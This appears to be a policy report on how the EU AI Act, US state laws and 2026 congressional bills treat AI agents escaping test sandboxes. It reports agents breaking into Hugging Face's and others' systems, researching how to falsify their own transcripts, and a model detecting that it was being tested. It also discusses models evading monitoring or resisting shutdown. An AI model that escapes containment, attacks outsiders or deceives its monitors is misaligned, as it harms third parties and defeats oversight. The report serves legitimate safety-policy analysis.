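### One escape under each law

Suppose a large developer with customers in Europe and all three states is testing an unreleased model's hacking ability. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train. It gets out of the sandbox, enters another company's servers and copies passwords and customer data. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $5 million.

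Under the three state laws, the escape is not reportable in itself. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
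- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The example clearly falls outside the first three. Its $5 million loss is 0.5 per cent of the billion-dollar threshold. The fourth could apply if the model had, say, falsified its logs to hide the break-in. The developer might reply that this happened during a test, but a hacking test is designed to elicit attacks on computers, not deception of the people running it. The developer would then have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI thinks no developer can make that judgment with confidence, and concludes that the law will often not cover a sandbox escape followed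 by a cyberattack.

A California executive order calls for recommendations on a new definition that would cover loss-of-control incidents like the one at Hugging Face. It is also unclear from public data whether the internal model behind most of that attack exceeded the computing-power threshold of 10^26 operations.

In the EU the difficulty is a definition written for something else. The Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning products set up for some use, and the drafters later borrowed the term for models without adapting it. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly fit the example. Lawyers generally seem to take "property" here to mean physical objects, and the break-in damaged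 none. (The American state laws expressly include intangible property, but their damage threshold is far too high for that to matter.)

In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the duty more broadly to include "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to the model, and the code of practice has similar wording. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission is the only enforcer and says it will act on its own interpretation. The Institute for Law & AI supports that interpretation because incident reports are supposed to keep regulators informed of the risks. It also argues that a breach counts when the model is the attacker, since the guidelines mention models that copy out their own weights. The term "serious" remains undefined.

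The developer could also argue that its model was never on the EU market. That defence was easier to rebut in July because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The Institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the law, including the internal model's part. A developer has a better case for staying silent when only an unreleased model is involved.

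| Instrument | Must the developer report the example? | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, on the Commission's reading, if the Act covers the unreleased model | AI Office | Without undue delay; within five days under the code |
| California SB 53 | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
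| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only in such a case of deception | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Only in such a case of deception | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No recipient | No deadline |

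All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains this requirement for New York.

OpenAI reported the July incident to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the public registry for Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June break-in at an Australian government health portal. Because OpenAI reported one attack on outsiders but not another under the same duty, there is good reason to doubt that the present wording will produce consistent reports.

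Shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped much in July, because most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed anything. Under the US state laws, the deadline starts running only when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. The Institute for Law & AI proposes adding a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that companies don't benefit from failing to look for incidents.

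Ordinary hacking law might also apply. The Institute sees a plausible argument for using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal statute against unauthorised access to computers, against developers in these cases. Courts would first have to resolve hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility, because the developer in the example wanted the model to attack a test target and nobody chose the real victim. Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers, but that wording fits a criminal using AI much better than a laboratory that lost control of a test. A prosecution would also come after the damage, and it would not create a duty to notify anyone.

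### The missing rules for test environments

The binding duties are nearly all general. Developers must manage catastrophic or systemic risk, protect their weights and, in the EU, evaluate their models. None of these laws requires a developer to cut a dangerous test off from the internet, to check before the test starts that a connection meant to be closed really is, or to have a red team try to break out. Developers may also use any closed-source component in the barrier. The closest thing to a design rule is the code's entry on sandboxes, which is voluntary.

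A company could therefore comply with every law described here and still repeat any of the three failures of 2026. No statute requires the simple connection check that would have caught the misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests. State law also did not prohibit OpenAI from restarting its tests so soon after agents had taken over its package server, unless the company's own framework ruled that out.

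The general duties are of some use here. The code treats cyber offences by a model as a systemic risk that signatories must address, so the Commission could argue that running hacking tests behind a single weak package server falls short of the duty to reduce such risks. Unlike a detailed rule, a general duty covers flaws that no drafter foresaw. But the Commission would have to argue each case without an agreed measure of adequate isolation, and it might learn of the weakness only after an escape. The developer also could not be sure in advance whether its sandbox was good enough.

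In the American states, the most specific containment rules in force will be those developers choose to write into their own frameworks. A company that promises two layers of isolation and a yearly breakout test risks penalties if it fails to deliver and, from 2028, criticism from an Illinois auditor. A competitor that promises less takes on less legal risk, so both have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

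## Which new containment duties have been proposed?

In December 2026, three detailed bills on the safety of the most capable AI models were before the US Congress, along with several outlines and unfinished drafts. One bill would require developers to submit their models for government testing, another to write and follow a safety plan, and the third to maintain a way to shut a model down. None of the three bills would require a sealed test environment or a breakout test, although supporters of two of them cited the escape from OpenAI's sandbox as a reason to act.

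A bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors must then reintroduce it. The three texts therefore matter mainly as drafts for the next Congress.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025, about ten months before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. It would cover anyone who develops, or has taken steps to start training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and supply whatever the department needs for it, which may include the model's code, training data and weights.

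A developer that refused could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. By comparison, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The programme would offer classified tests by red teams as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors". The bill connects these tests with jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), so the red teams would attack the model rather than the sandbox around it, which is the target of a breakout test. The bill would not require the department to run breakout tests, but the department could choose to, because the programme has to estimate how likely a "loss-of-control scenario" is, and the bill defines that term to include a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended.

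The department would also have to "develop recommended containment protocols" from its test results. Developers could ignore these recommendations, though they might become binding later. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including proposed standards and licensing requirements. Congress would have to pass another law to put the plan into effect.

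The bill would probably not have changed how OpenAI ran its tests in July. It restricts deployment, which it defines as giving someone outside the company access to the model, so a developer that cooperates with the programme can keep testing the model on its own machines as it likes. The bill also has no rule on how the Department of Energy should isolate the models it receives. This is a serious omission, because the agents in AISI's July test attacked outsiders while a government body was running them.

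The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. In mid-2026, the bill-tracking site Legisletter listed no later action on its page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July 2026. Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

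- Every developer that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the government.
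- A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess continually whether its safety measures are adequate.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and receive the reports. The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who opts in could seek up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

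Most of this resembles the state laws, but an important addition is that the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. California's SB 53 leaves these to the developer. The requirements must at least cover a list of topics that includes deciding whether to use a model internally, protecting model weights and responding to incidents, but not isolating tests. An Under Secretary could try to add test isolation as a way of reducing catastrophic risk, but a developer could object that the bill's sponsors describe the rule-making power as "narrow" in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

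The other possible source of containment duties is the verification organisation. It would have access to the developer's systems and staff, report at least every six months, and have to consider risks from internal use. Before it gets a licence, it must submit a plan of its methods. It could propose regular breakout tests in that plan, and the Under Secretary could approve them.

However, the bill considers a developer's safety measures adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could find a weakness in the sandbox and still have to accept it because the model was expected to be very useful. This is a poor standard for a containment rule, since the company gets most of the benefit from a successful model while other people bear much of the risk of an escape.

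FRONTIER would do much more than the state laws to get escapes reported. It counts any "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, whereas the state laws require that someone die or be injured. The developer in the previous section's example would probably have to report the escape within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. This is not certain because the bill does not define loss of control. A developer could argue that a model instructed to hack was under control but had picked the wrong target.

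The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

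The power covers internal use, so it could stop a series of hacking tests. The threshold for a catastrophe is the same as in the state laws, but the Secretary could act before the harm occurred. After the July attack, a Secretary could have argued that agents able to take over Hugging Face's servers might do damage on that scale elsewhere. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

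The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. This could become a problem for containment. A model's hacking ability also depends on how it was trained, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is more flexible because it allows any new definition that Congress approves.

FRONTIER would also stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A developer's written promise to isolate its tests would then be enforceable under federal law, with a daily penalty, but states could no longer require a stronger framework.

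Several of the bill's supporters had the July escape in mind. *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* quotes a statement Trahan gave Nextgov, in which she called it a case of a model "escaping containment." In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, her colleague Erin Houchin referred to a system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment. Yet the bill would mostly help the government learn of such an escape and respond to it.

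The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and it may change considerably. Citing Politico, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

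### The AI Kill Switch Act and its exemption for tests

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The draft that Lieu posted covers AI systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It applies only to companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

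The Department of Homeland Security would write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users' access or shut it down completely. Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. If the department determined that one had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

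The draft has no rules for sandboxes, but a kill switch is also a containment measure because it limits how long an escaped model can keep acting. Its value depends on someone noticing the escape, and OpenAI took eleven days to notice one in July.

Press reports that the bill exempts events during red-teaming are correct. The draft defines a covered incident as one of four occurrences "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The four are:

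- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended behaviour by a model kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The July attack would fit the last description well, since OpenAI never intended its agents to break into Hugging Face. But the agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, which is a structured test in the ordinary sense. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event apparently would not trigger the emergency power. It also would not trigger the reporting duty, which depends on the same definition. OpenAI would still have needed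 a working kill switch, since that duty does not depend on an incident.

The exemption could be read to exclude agents that are running commands on another company's servers, because the draft defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment" and those agents have left that environment. However, the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the draft neither defines nor limits to a controlled environment. The draft repeats the whole exclusion in its definition of a loss-of-control scenario. A court could still decide that the drafters never meant to excuse an attack on outsiders, but the wording alone better supports a developer that wants to stay silent.

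The drafters had a sensible reason to include some exemption. Evaluators deliberately provoke models into hiding things or resisting shutdown, and without an exemption every successful test might require a report to the government. The drafters were also probably not thinking of an escape, since the draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face or OpenAI had disclosed the attack, as Virtualization & Cloud Review points out in *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*. The sponsors cited the attack only when they announced the bill on 23 July.

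A small amendment would solve the problem by limiting the exemption to behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment. Developers would not have to report a model that lies to its evaluators in a sealed test, but they would have to report one that attacks someone outside it. Without this change, the bill would not cover the incident its sponsors used to justify it, or the Claude incidents disclosed soon afterwards.

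It is also unclear whether the bill covers models that a company keeps to itself. To be covered, a company must make "such technology" available to others. This could mean that OpenAI is covered for all its large models because it sells some of them, or that each model is covered only once it is on sale. Under the narrower reading, even the kill-switch duty would not have applied to the internal research model that did most of the damage.

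Congress had not acted on the bill by the November election. Lieu planned to push for it in the new Congress, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### The Senate's duty of care

The Senate's main effort in 2026, which never became a bill, was a "duty of care" that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government might also gain the power to block an unsafe release, subject to challenge in federal court, and states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of these risks. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* attributes these details to unnamed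 Senate aides and a lobbyist.

A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable, and neither report mentions a penalty or a numerical threshold.

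A duty of care is the most general form of risk management. It could still improve containment if courts or officials judged what was reasonable by good practice elsewhere. After 2026, it would be hard to defend running a hacking test without first checking the internet connection. But the plan as reported focuses on products and releases. The power to block a release would not stop a model from escaping while its developer is still testing it, so the text would have to cover internal use explicitly.

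Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by the end of September, with no agreed text and no prospect of a committee vote before the election. Cruz later said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

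### Other bills and plans for the next Congress

Crowell & Moring describe several further proposals, some of which are closer to containment than their titles suggest. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representative Josh Gottheimer, would direct NIST to write standards for organisations that use AI agents, including several layers of security. It is the closest of the proposals to a design standard, but it covers the secure use of agents, so it might not apply to a laboratory testing an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

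Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require developers to report any loss of control over autonomous agents and any failure of critical safeguards. The framework appears to fit the July attack better than any law in force. Moran, the co-sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in June, according to Nextgov.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. A company in Hugging Face's position could recover its losses, which would give developers a financial reason to build better sandboxes without a regulator having to define what a good sandbox is. Lawsuits are less useful when victims don't notice an attack, as happened with some of the organisations that Claude broke into.

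Other proposals would restrict development itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents demonstrated in July. A pause would reduce the need for containment by leaving fewer dangerous models to test, but it would not settle how to test existing models.

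Representative Ro Khanna was reportedly planning a bill with criminal penalties for employees who disable technical safeguards. Such a bill would need an exception for evaluations deliberately run without a model's filters. That exception could require proof that the test environment is secure, although the reports of Khanna's plan mention no such condition.

The November elections improved the prospects for some of these ideas. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They still won't be able to pass a law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules because existing powers were sufficient. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives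 if every member votes.

The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December, there was still no clear consensus on which ideas would go into a final bill. It lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency and kill switches among the leading proposals, but not sealed test environments.

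### Proposals from companies and campaigners

The companies' main joint commitment is an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with Trump in September. It is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, the Associated Press reports.

OpenAI had earlier published its own blueprint for a federal law, with evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports, third-party audits and a condition for government procurement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that these requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. It argues that the duties in the blueprint are steps in a sequence, and that the first steps are missing.

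The same objection applies to containment, because a law that required auditors to certify a sandbox would achieve little until someone had decided what a good sandbox has to withstand. FRONTIER deals with this partly by requiring the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements within 180 days, while the first audits are due only after a year. It is doubtful that a new office could write good technical rules in six months.

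On 16 September, a coalition of campaigners that included Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding safety standards written by the government and compulsory independent evaluation of models before both internal and external deployment (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition also wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, which conflicts with FRONTIER as introduced.

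Extending evaluation to internal deployment would close a gap in most existing rules. But the coalition cites models that escaped human oversight as a reason for more evaluation, and the most serious of those escapes happened during an evaluation. The letter includes no specific request about the conditions for these tests.

Other groups go further. Irreplaceable, a new advocacy organisation, started a campaign in December to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation.

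### Does any proposal require a breakout test?

Neither the text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the posted draft of the Kill Switch Act requires a breakout test. FRONTIER's list of framework topics doesn't include one, nor does its sponsors' summary of the whole bill. Crowell & Moring mention none in their descriptions of the other bills on frontier models and cybersecurity.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to requiring a breakout test. It would make testing by expert red teams compulsory and require the government to develop recommended containment protocols. To require a breakout test, the bill would also have to give the red teams a mandate to attack the developer's own test environment as well as its model, and make a developer whose sandbox failed fix it before testing resumed. Without the second requirement, the government could discover a serious weakness and only describe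 it in a report.

| Kind of rule | Nearest proposals | What is missing for containment |
|---|---|---|
| Design rule | Kill Switch Act: ability to shut a model down. Stop Rogue AI Act: standards for layered security around agents | Limits on a test environment's connections to the outside |
| Test rule | Hawley–Blumenthal bill: compulsory government testing. Senate draft: government auditors. Coalition letter: independent evaluation before internal use | Any requirement to attack the sandbox as well as the model |
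| Process rule | FRONTIER Act: safety framework with federal minimum requirements and outside verification. Senate draft: proof of reasonable steps | Isolation of tests as a topic the developer must address |
| Reporting rule | FRONTIER Act: report within 72 hours. Kill Switch Act: report within 15 days. Cantwell framework: prompt reports of loss of control | A definition of loss of control in FRONTIER, and coverage of escapes during tests in the Kill Switch Act |

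## Should dangerous tests be sealed off from the internet?

None of the bills before Congress would make developers cut a dangerous test off from the internet. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, thinks the law should require this. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) proposes that any test or task with a high likelihood of harming third parties should run in a monitored sandbox that is disconnected from other systems. It mentions deployers as well as developers, so the duty could apply to firms that run risky tests on other companies' models.

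They want lawmakers to focus on risks that the incidents have already demonstrated. They think long-established practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented the Hugging Face attack or reduced the damage. In a follow-up, *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) add that developers noticed most of the incidents only long afterwards because they monitored their tests poorly.

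If the proposal had applied to a British government body, it would have ruled out AISI's test, which had open internet access. A strict reading would also have ruled out the package mirror that OpenAI's agents broke through. The proposal would have changed less at Anthropic, where everyone involved already believed the tests were offline. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, which supplied Anthropic's test environments, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026).

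An isolation rule therefore needs a check that stops the test if the isolation is missing. Some software runs anyway. GitLab, which sells a platform for coding agents, says that if a job lacks the privileges its sandbox needs, the job runs unprotected and the log shows a warning. Administrators can now choose a setting that makes the job fail instead, but GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container images. SC Media's commentary for buyers of AI tests, *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, suggests that evaluators also record each run's configuration, so that they can tell months later which runs a fault affected.

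### What testers lose

The most immediate loss from sealing off a test is that the model can't download software packages as it works. Choosing a tool halfway through an attack is part of what a skilled hacker does, so a test that prevents this understates what the model can do.

Software in a sealed environment also goes out of date. This hardly matters for a benchmark such as ExploitGym, where the agent attacks a known flaw and the faulty version has to stay in place. It matters more for the barrier's hypervisor and package server, because their security fixes also come from outside. If nobody updates them, they accumulate publicly known flaws. OpenAI's agents used a publicly known Linux flaw when they broke into the company's own research network in July, in an incident separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

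Sealing tests off from the internet makes cloud computing harder to use. Gold (2026), in *What went wrong*, quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wants companies to sandbox more aggressively. She says this might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug into the network there. That is a heavy burden for a company used to launching tens of thousands of agents remotely, but a much lighter one if it applies only to a few especially dangerous tests.

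Finally, the model may detect that the environment is artificial and behave differently. Testers can partly fix this without connecting the test to the internet. MINT Research's *AI Security and Frontier Hazards* (2026) reports that Meta's model Muse suspected it was being tested in about 30 per cent of early runs, but in only six of 321 after a patch.

### Substitutes for a live connection

A local copy of a package library solves most of the download problem. Unlike OpenAI's mirror, which fetched packages from the internet on request, a local copy sits on a disk inside the sealed environment and has no internet connection, so an agent that takes over the server gains no route out. The agent would still control a machine that other agents may be using. In July, agents used the package server as a message board, and they could do the same with an offline one unless each run had its own copy.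 Someone also has to choose which packages to include, and whoever brings in updates can bring in malicious code with them.

A data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, can keep such a copy up to date. For example, it may have a light transmitter on one side of the link and only a receiver on the other. If it points inwards, it can deliver packages and security fixes without giving the agent a way to send anything. The agent therefore can't request a missing package, and an automatic channel for such requests would give it a new way to send data out.

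A diode that points outwards can carry logs to the people monitoring the test. The risk then shifts to whoever reads the logs, because the agent writes part of them. A log entry could contain code that attacks the program opening it, or text meant to mislead an AI model that reviews it. This is a realistic worry because in July many agents researched how to falsify their own transcripts.

Simulated internet services replace real websites, registries and mail servers with copies. Malware analysts have long done something similar. Akamai's *What Is Sandboxing?*, a security vendor's guide, describes sandboxes that generate fake mouse movements, keystrokes and dummy files so that malware behaves as it would on a real person's computer. In an AI test, a simulated registry could accept a malicious package and a simulated company could install it. Claude Mythos 5 could have completed its attack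 through the Python registry there without reaching 15 real systems.

However, a simulated internet contains only what testers thought to include, and real people are hard to imitate. Simulation also makes an accidental connection to the real internet more dangerous, because the model has reason to dismiss signs that a target is real. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) recounts that Mythos 5 took the year 2026 on a computer as evidence that its surroundings were staged. A simulated internet is safe only if testers have cut the real connection and checked that it is cut.

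### The case for connected tests

Security firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that the malware inside can't hurt anyone. After the escapes, some specialists began to argue for less isolation when testing AI models. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, reports that Lahav and others think certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Lahav says testers have to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to measure what a model can do.

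This is partly an argument about safety. If a sealed test misses a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards, exposing the public to more risk than a connected test would have created. AISI's connected runs show what a sealed test might miss. *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, an article on the Spanish-language trade site Diario TI, reports that in the most serious sequence an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented false identities to pressure one of its maintainers. A simulated maintainer might not have drawn out the same behaviour, but the real one had never agreed to take part.

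Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, makes a weaker argument in the Bloomberg article. He says that models are already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not, and that "the damage is done". That may be true of past tests, but it doesn't justify exposing new victims in future ones.

Irregular, whose business is testing models for the big developers, has a commercial stake in the debate. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) calls it "not a disinterested party" because its own misconfigurations let models online. The firm raised $80 million in 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Its technology chief, Omer Nevo, says in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* that its work with the leading laboratories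 has deepened since the incidents. More elaborate tests would probably bring it more business. But its existing product is a closed environment, so connected tests are not its only commercial interest, and the argument about realism has to be judged on its merits.

Those who favour sealed tests begin with the risk to people outside the test. In an op-ed, J.B. Branch compares a sandbox to a wind tunnel, where a failing aircraft can't endanger anyone outside the building. The comparison also lends a little support to the other side, because manufacturers fly a prototype outside the tunnel before they sell the aircraft, though they need permission first. Mondaq's *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again*, a legal commentary, concludes from the incidents that isolation has become a primary safeguard rather than a backstop. This follows because evaluators have usually switched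 off the other safeguards in hacking tests.

They also doubt that controlled access stays controlled. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the FRONTIER Act, argues that nobody can make a networked environment truly secure. That claim is too sweeping to settle the matter, but GitLab's security analysis gives a concrete reason for concern. An agent that takes over a service on an allowlist can use its connections, so every service added to the list extends what the agent can reach. OpenAI's agents did this with the package mirror.

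A live internet connection does not guarantee a realistic test. The models in Irregular's environments had access to the real internet, but they generally assumed that the real computers they found were part of the exercise. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so this is weak evidence about connected tests in general.

The case for sealing is stronger for most hacking tests. An agent can find flaws in a program, write an attack and move through a company's network using copies of the real programs and networks. Testers can treat the score as a minimum and assume that the model would do somewhat better outside the sealed environment. Lahav's argument is strongest for tests of attacks that depend on real people or on the open internet as a whole, which are also the tests most likely to hurt outsiders.

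A compromise is to open the connection in stages. Diario TI relays a proposal by Ava Callegari of WebProNews that begins with simulated networks and artificial targets. Tests would then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval. This keeps most of the benefit of a sealed test, provided developers can't skip the first stages for convenience.

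### Which tests count as dangerous?

A rule based on the EFF's wording would have to specify how to judge the "high likelihood" of harm. Otherwise, a developer could reason that harm is unlikely because its sandbox is good, then use that conclusion to justify a weaker sandbox. The rule should therefore base that judgment on what the agent would probably do if the sandbox failed.

Listing the types of test to seal off, starting with offensive hacking, would be simpler but would miss some of the early warnings at OpenAI, where an agent with a spreadsheet task tried to get online in May. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an op-ed, suggests tying safeguards to an agent's powers, such as whether it can run code, use credentials or contact outside systems. An inspector can check these more easily than a model's intelligence. But on its own, this criterion would cover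 millions of ordinary coding jobs.

The two approaches work better together. A rule could require full isolation when a highly capable model can run code and either has instructions to attack something or is running without its usual safeguards. Other runs of the same model could keep a filtered connection. Under this rule, the spreadsheet agent might still have had a permitted path to the internet, so runs with a filtered connection would also need monitoring.

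The drafters could borrow the Kill Switch Act's phrase "red-teaming or other structured testing" for an isolation rule. An op-ed in CyberScoop criticises the phrase as an exemption, but in an isolation rule its breadth would require more tests to be isolated.

### What does "disconnected" mean?

LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, described OpenAI's sandbox as an environment without access to the internet. In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, security expert Junade Ali said OpenAI had given an offensive agent "indirect access to the internet". Both were describing the same network, so a rule that seals tests off from the internet would have to cover indirect connections expressly.

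Taken literally, though, "disconnected from other systems" would make most tests impossible, because the model usually runs outside the sandbox and has to send commands into it. The legal boundary should therefore enclose the sandbox, the package server, the controlling software and the computers that run the model. An outside evaluator that uses a developer's model over the internet would need a narrow exception for that link, which should carry only the model's commands and their results.

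The rule should also state whether a firewall setting is enough to seal off a test. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the head of the software company Coder, describes a grading scheme for sandboxes that ranks controls an operator can reconfigure below those built into the sandbox's structure. For the most dangerous tests, removing the network cable is safer than relying on a setting.

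Even with monitoring, an open connection is less safe than a sealed one. Experts cited by Globes think monitoring could have revealed the open connection in time to stop Irregular's tests. But OpenAI's new target is to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes, and Mythos 5's malicious package was online for only about an hour, so an alarm at that speed could have come after some of the damage.

Approving each action in advance would be safer but hardly feasible on a large scale. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack contains roughly 17,600 actions. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Human approval suits a short test with a few agents, and Ji's suggestion of a manual network cut-off would be a sensible addition.

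### Who may grant exceptions?

The developer shouldn't decide alone whether to seal off a test, because it saves money by not sealing it while outsiders bear the risk. An evaluator that sells the test has a similar conflict of interest. If a test has a short list of real targets, their owners can consent, as owners do when they hire people to attack their systems. SC Media lists what the parties to such an engagement normally agree on in advance, including targets, excluded systems, credentials and conditions for stopping.

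Testers can't get consent for dangerous tests on the open internet, because they can't ask everyone who might be harmed. A public authority with technical staff would need to approve exceptions for these tests, and a government institute that runs its own tests should have to apply to a separate body. Each permission should cover one test for a fixed period and name a person who can cut the connection.

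The authority would also have to answer quickly. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Harvard computer scientist James Mickens calls for regulation that balances safety with the speed of development. The American state laws set no minimum standard for testing, so a developer that found the approval process too slow could run an easier test and learn less about its model.

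## How does a breakout test work, and what does passing one prove?

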